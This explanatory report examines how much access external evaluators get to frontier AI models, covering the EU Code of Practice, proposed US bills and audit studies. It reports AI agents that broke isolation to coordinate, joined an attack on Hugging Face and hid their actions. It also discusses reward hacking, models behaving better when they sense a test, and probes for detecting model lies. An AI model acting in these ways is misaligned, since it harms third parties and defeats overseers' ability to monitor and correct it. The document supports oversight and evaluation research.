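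The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers model evaluations. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign must assess their models for four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

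Appendix 3.4 lists what an evaluation team should receive:

- **Access to the model.** This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, which are the model's written reasoning. It also includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Examples are the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results.
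- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.
- **Resources.** The team needs enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators. A developer must use such evaluators unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed an assessment, or an early search finds nobody qualified. External evaluators must have security procedures and protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which addresses some of testers' confidentiality problems. The developer can require background checks for anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights.

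The words "as appropriate" are vague because the European Commission does not specify when an evaluation needs gradients. It also tells developers to consider the security risks of deeper access. An evaluator can cite the Code when asking for gradients, but a developer can reply that a particular test doesn't need them. The Code covers only evaluations of these risks, so it gives no access to a university researcher who wants to study how training shapes behaviour, or to a photographer who wants to know whether a model was trained on their pictures.

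### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed a more specific reading in January 2026. They noted that the Code recognises three standards of appropriate practice: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. They matched each to a level of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
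| 1 | Black-box: outputs, sometimes with chains of thought | Topics included and excluded | Best practice | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk |
| 2 | Grey-box: also logits, some activations and ordinary fine-tuning | Share of the data that could help with both harmless and dangerous work | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | White-box: also gradients, full activations and fine-tuning with a custom loss | Detailed composition, and controlled searches of the data | More innovative | Step changes in capability; release decisions that depend on the results |

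On this reading, a developer could match the state of the art without giving anyone access to gradients. Level 3 also combines gradients with searches of the training data, and attribution research needs both.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published work and discussions with experts, not on experiments comparing what evaluators find at each level. They expect the standards to change. They cite the tampering study by Che and colleagues as part of their argument that level 3 probably allows the most accurate risk assessments. But the strongest attacks in that study used fine-tuning, which level 2 already allows.

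### What evaluators have received

Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. That is roughly a quarter of the time the Code suggests. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tools and can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Such deadlines would limit the use of gradients even if a developer provided them. Matlin and colleagues, for example, would have needed about 220 GPUs running continuously to finish their attribution study of a 7-billion-parameter model in a week. An evaluator could complete attribution patching or a gradient-based search for jailbreaks much sooner, but only with code that already works on the developer's system.

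Some evaluators have received versions of a model without its usual safeguards. Participants in an online discussion of the 2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* said that OpenAI had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release. They also said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model with its restrictions on AI research removed. This kind of access lets evaluators see what a model will do when nothing blocks it, but not how it works inside.

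Government institutes have had early access to many models, but they can lose it. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar US organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. A week earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic's reasons are unknown. The US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models in June, and UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift.

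The dispute was about whether the institute could test the model at all, not which internals it could examine. A right to gradients would have made no difference, because the developer had not invited the institute to test the model.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

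- **Time.** Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- **Scope.** The two sides agreed on seven questions. How the behaviour arose during training was not among them.
- **Evidence.** The investigators received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
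- **The model.** They could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had closed the model to its own researchers too.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI granted this access voluntarily. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines critical incidents narrowly.

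The investigators used text alone to reconstruct how the agents found each other, divided the work and tried to hide what they had done. But text is weaker evidence of why training had produced agents that would behave this way, which is the kind of question training data attribution is meant to answer. OpenAI's technical report discusses reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

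In July, METR had asked for much broader access in investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, it suggested ablation tests, which involve retraining the model without part of its training data to see what changes.

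The Decoder's account of the request does not mention gradients, but investigators could use influence functions to choose which data to remove. METR also asked whether particular reinforcement learning runs had caused the behaviour. Most tests of influence estimates have used pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### Bills before the US Congress

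*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Rules for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
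| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The bills differ on who would run the tests, but the new regulator would probably have to decide many of the details, including which internals an evaluator may see. The SAFE AI Act would make gradient access easiest, because its evaluators would work inside the companies and could leave the gradients on the companies' machines. Its three sponsors announced the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

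The White House has moved faster, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Companies may also voluntarily place evaluators inside their offices. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on "embedded evaluation". They describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger group of outside auditors with less access but more independence.

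### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in 2024, arguing that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, whose team includes Casper, repeat the main reasons. When evaluators can only prompt a model, the result depends heavily on which prompts they try. Black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Evaluators with white-box access can use more methods, look for knowledge that safety training has hidden, and check a developer's claims instead of relying on them.

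These arguments are convincing for white-box access as a whole, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from gradients. Fine-tuning can bring out hidden knowledge, and activations can show whether a model represents something it doesn't write. The claim about jailbreaks has also weakened since Nasr and colleagues showed that people and automated search can break most defences without gradients.

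More direct evidence comes from an experiment called an auditing game, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues write in their summary that access to the model's weights and training data led to success, while a team limited to an API failed.

The result supports deep access but doesn't show which part of that access helped. Someone with the weights can compute gradients, read activations and fine-tune the model, and someone with the training data can search it for suspicious texts. To measure the value of gradients, researchers would have to give two groups of teams the same access to activations, fine-tuning and training data, and give gradients to only one group. The comparison also had too few teams to estimate reliably how often API access would fail.

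### Parity between insiders and outsiders

Another argument is that outside researchers should have the same access as a company's own researchers. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between the two groups could widen if companies keep their best models internal or release them months late. Its main concern is that outsiders need powerful models to speed up their safety research. It ranks limits on techniques such as fine-tuning as the least serious of five possible causes of the gap. This argument is about using models as assistants, so it provides little support for gradient access.

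One commenter on the essay thought fine-tuning and access to internals were much more important for studying models than for using them, and that this access mattered about as much as the ability to use the models. The commenter also expected that when safety work mattered most, most of it would happen outside the leading company. If so, restricting deep access to that company's employees would exclude most of the people able to do the work.

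Parity also matters for checking a developer's conclusions. Anthropic used an attribution graph to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 had not deliberately lied about a tool's answer. Outsiders can read the argument but can't build another graph of the model or test whether a different prompt gives the same result. Gradients would help, but outsiders would also need Anthropic's trained features.

If a developer says that a model's harmful behavior came from a particular dataset, an outsider has few ways to check this without the developer's help. With access to the model's gradients and the training data, the outsider could look for other explanations that a proxy model might miss.

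### How much extra access improved three audits

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access directly in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it received and how large it was. The first level of access was the model's output, and further levels added logits or token probabilities, then activations from the last layer, then those from earlier layers.

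The first audit estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from the other, the gap is 0.10. The second audit checked whether a developer had secretly replaced the model's answer to one input with its answer to another. Both used more than a thousand small classifiers. The third tried to detect lies in the output of four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

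| Audit | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | With a large enough probe, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Replaced answers | Raised AUROC from 0.50, no better than guessing, to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Lies | The last layer's activations raised AUROC by 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised AUROC by 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them |

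The fairness result makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who wants to measure it more accurately needs more outputs, not access to the model's layers. When the developer replaced answers, it chose false ones that looked plausible, so the output alone gave no sign of the switch, but activations from the layer closest to the input did.

In detecting lies, the auditor could partly make up for a lack of access with more data. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With activations from one layer, they reached 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. The benefit also varied by model. Full access raised the AUROC by 0.21 for a Mistral model but only 0.08 for a Gemma model, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

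But probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. On one new kind, the probes for two models did no better than guessing, and access to more layers made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. Deeper access could therefore make an auditor more confident in a method that fails in real use.

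These results suggest that more access doesn't always improve an audit, but they are weak evidence about gradients because none of the probes received any. Activations from another layer often repeat information the auditor already has. A gradient shows what would change the output, which activations alone don't show, so gradients could be much more or less useful than an extra layer.

The study also left out weights and training data. Each score reflects only what these particular probes could do, so better methods might get more from the same access. Researchers could still apply the study's approach to gradients by adding them as another level of access on an open-weight model and measuring whether audits improve more than they would with extra queries or computing power.

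### What specialist evaluators ask for first

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, contains the clearest list of demands from evaluators. AVERI later took part in the Gemini enclave pilot. The paper addresses evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Apollo and OpenAI had tested this on OpenAI's o3 model by editing its written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required control over the model's reasoning, but not access to its activations or gradients.

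Such suspicions don't always appear in a model's written output. Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, while its output mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in two models, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research therefore asks for the following as a minimum:

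- raw chains of thought
- fine-tuning
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- all relevant tools
- activations

It also calls for a way to suppress evaluation awareness if the company uses one in its own tests. The article mentions gradients only when describing the EU Code.

These requests leave out gradients because the methods behind them don't need the model's gradients. A common way to find the pattern for a concept is to subtract the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. If the averages are (4, 1) for prompts that look like tests and (1, 1) for ordinary ones, the difference, (3, 0), is the direction to look for or suppress. Training a probe on activations does use gradients, but only the probe's, which the evaluator can compute without the developer's help.

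Apollo calls its request white-box access, but most of it would count as grey-box access under Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Both proposals rank activations and fine-tuning as more urgent than gradients. However, Apollo specialises in studying deception, so its list covers what that work requires, and a researcher who wants to trace behaviour to training data would need a different list.

Apollo's third recommendation could still cover gradients. Under it, external evaluators should have access equivalent to what the company's internal evaluators used, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. If a developer relied on gradient-based attribution in its own safety assessment, external evaluators could ask to run the same analysis. The developer could meet that request by returning attribution scores instead of gradients.

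### Developers' security concerns

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about white-box access. Charnock and colleagues consider it the greatest security risk of their three access levels, because activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. They also mention that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another, and that supervising evaluators takes up the time of employees who may have no experience with it.

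They still conclude that developers can probably manage these risks with restricted interfaces, on-site work, temporary accounts and legal agreements. This conclusion is more convincing for a service that returns a limited number of scores than for one that returns full parameter gradients. The European Commission also recommends limiting output to protect unreleased weights, so a developer could cap what leaves its servers and still follow the Code.

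The access that developers already grant is also risky. A dishonest evaluator could directly use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, whereas an attacker would need to take several further steps to make use of a gradient. But it is still reasonable for a company to be cautious about gradients even if it trusts the same evaluators with an unprotected model, because it can withdraw access to the model but couldn't recover the weights if gradients helped someone copy them.

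Companies also need protection against their own employees, many of whom can already use the models' internals. The commenter who separated using models from studying them expected companies to build interfaces that stay secure even if an employee turns hostile, which would also make outside access easier to provide. The commenter argued that if a company gave access to one outsider for every five employees who had it, the total risk would not rise by much. This assumes the company can check outsiders as thoroughly as its staff.
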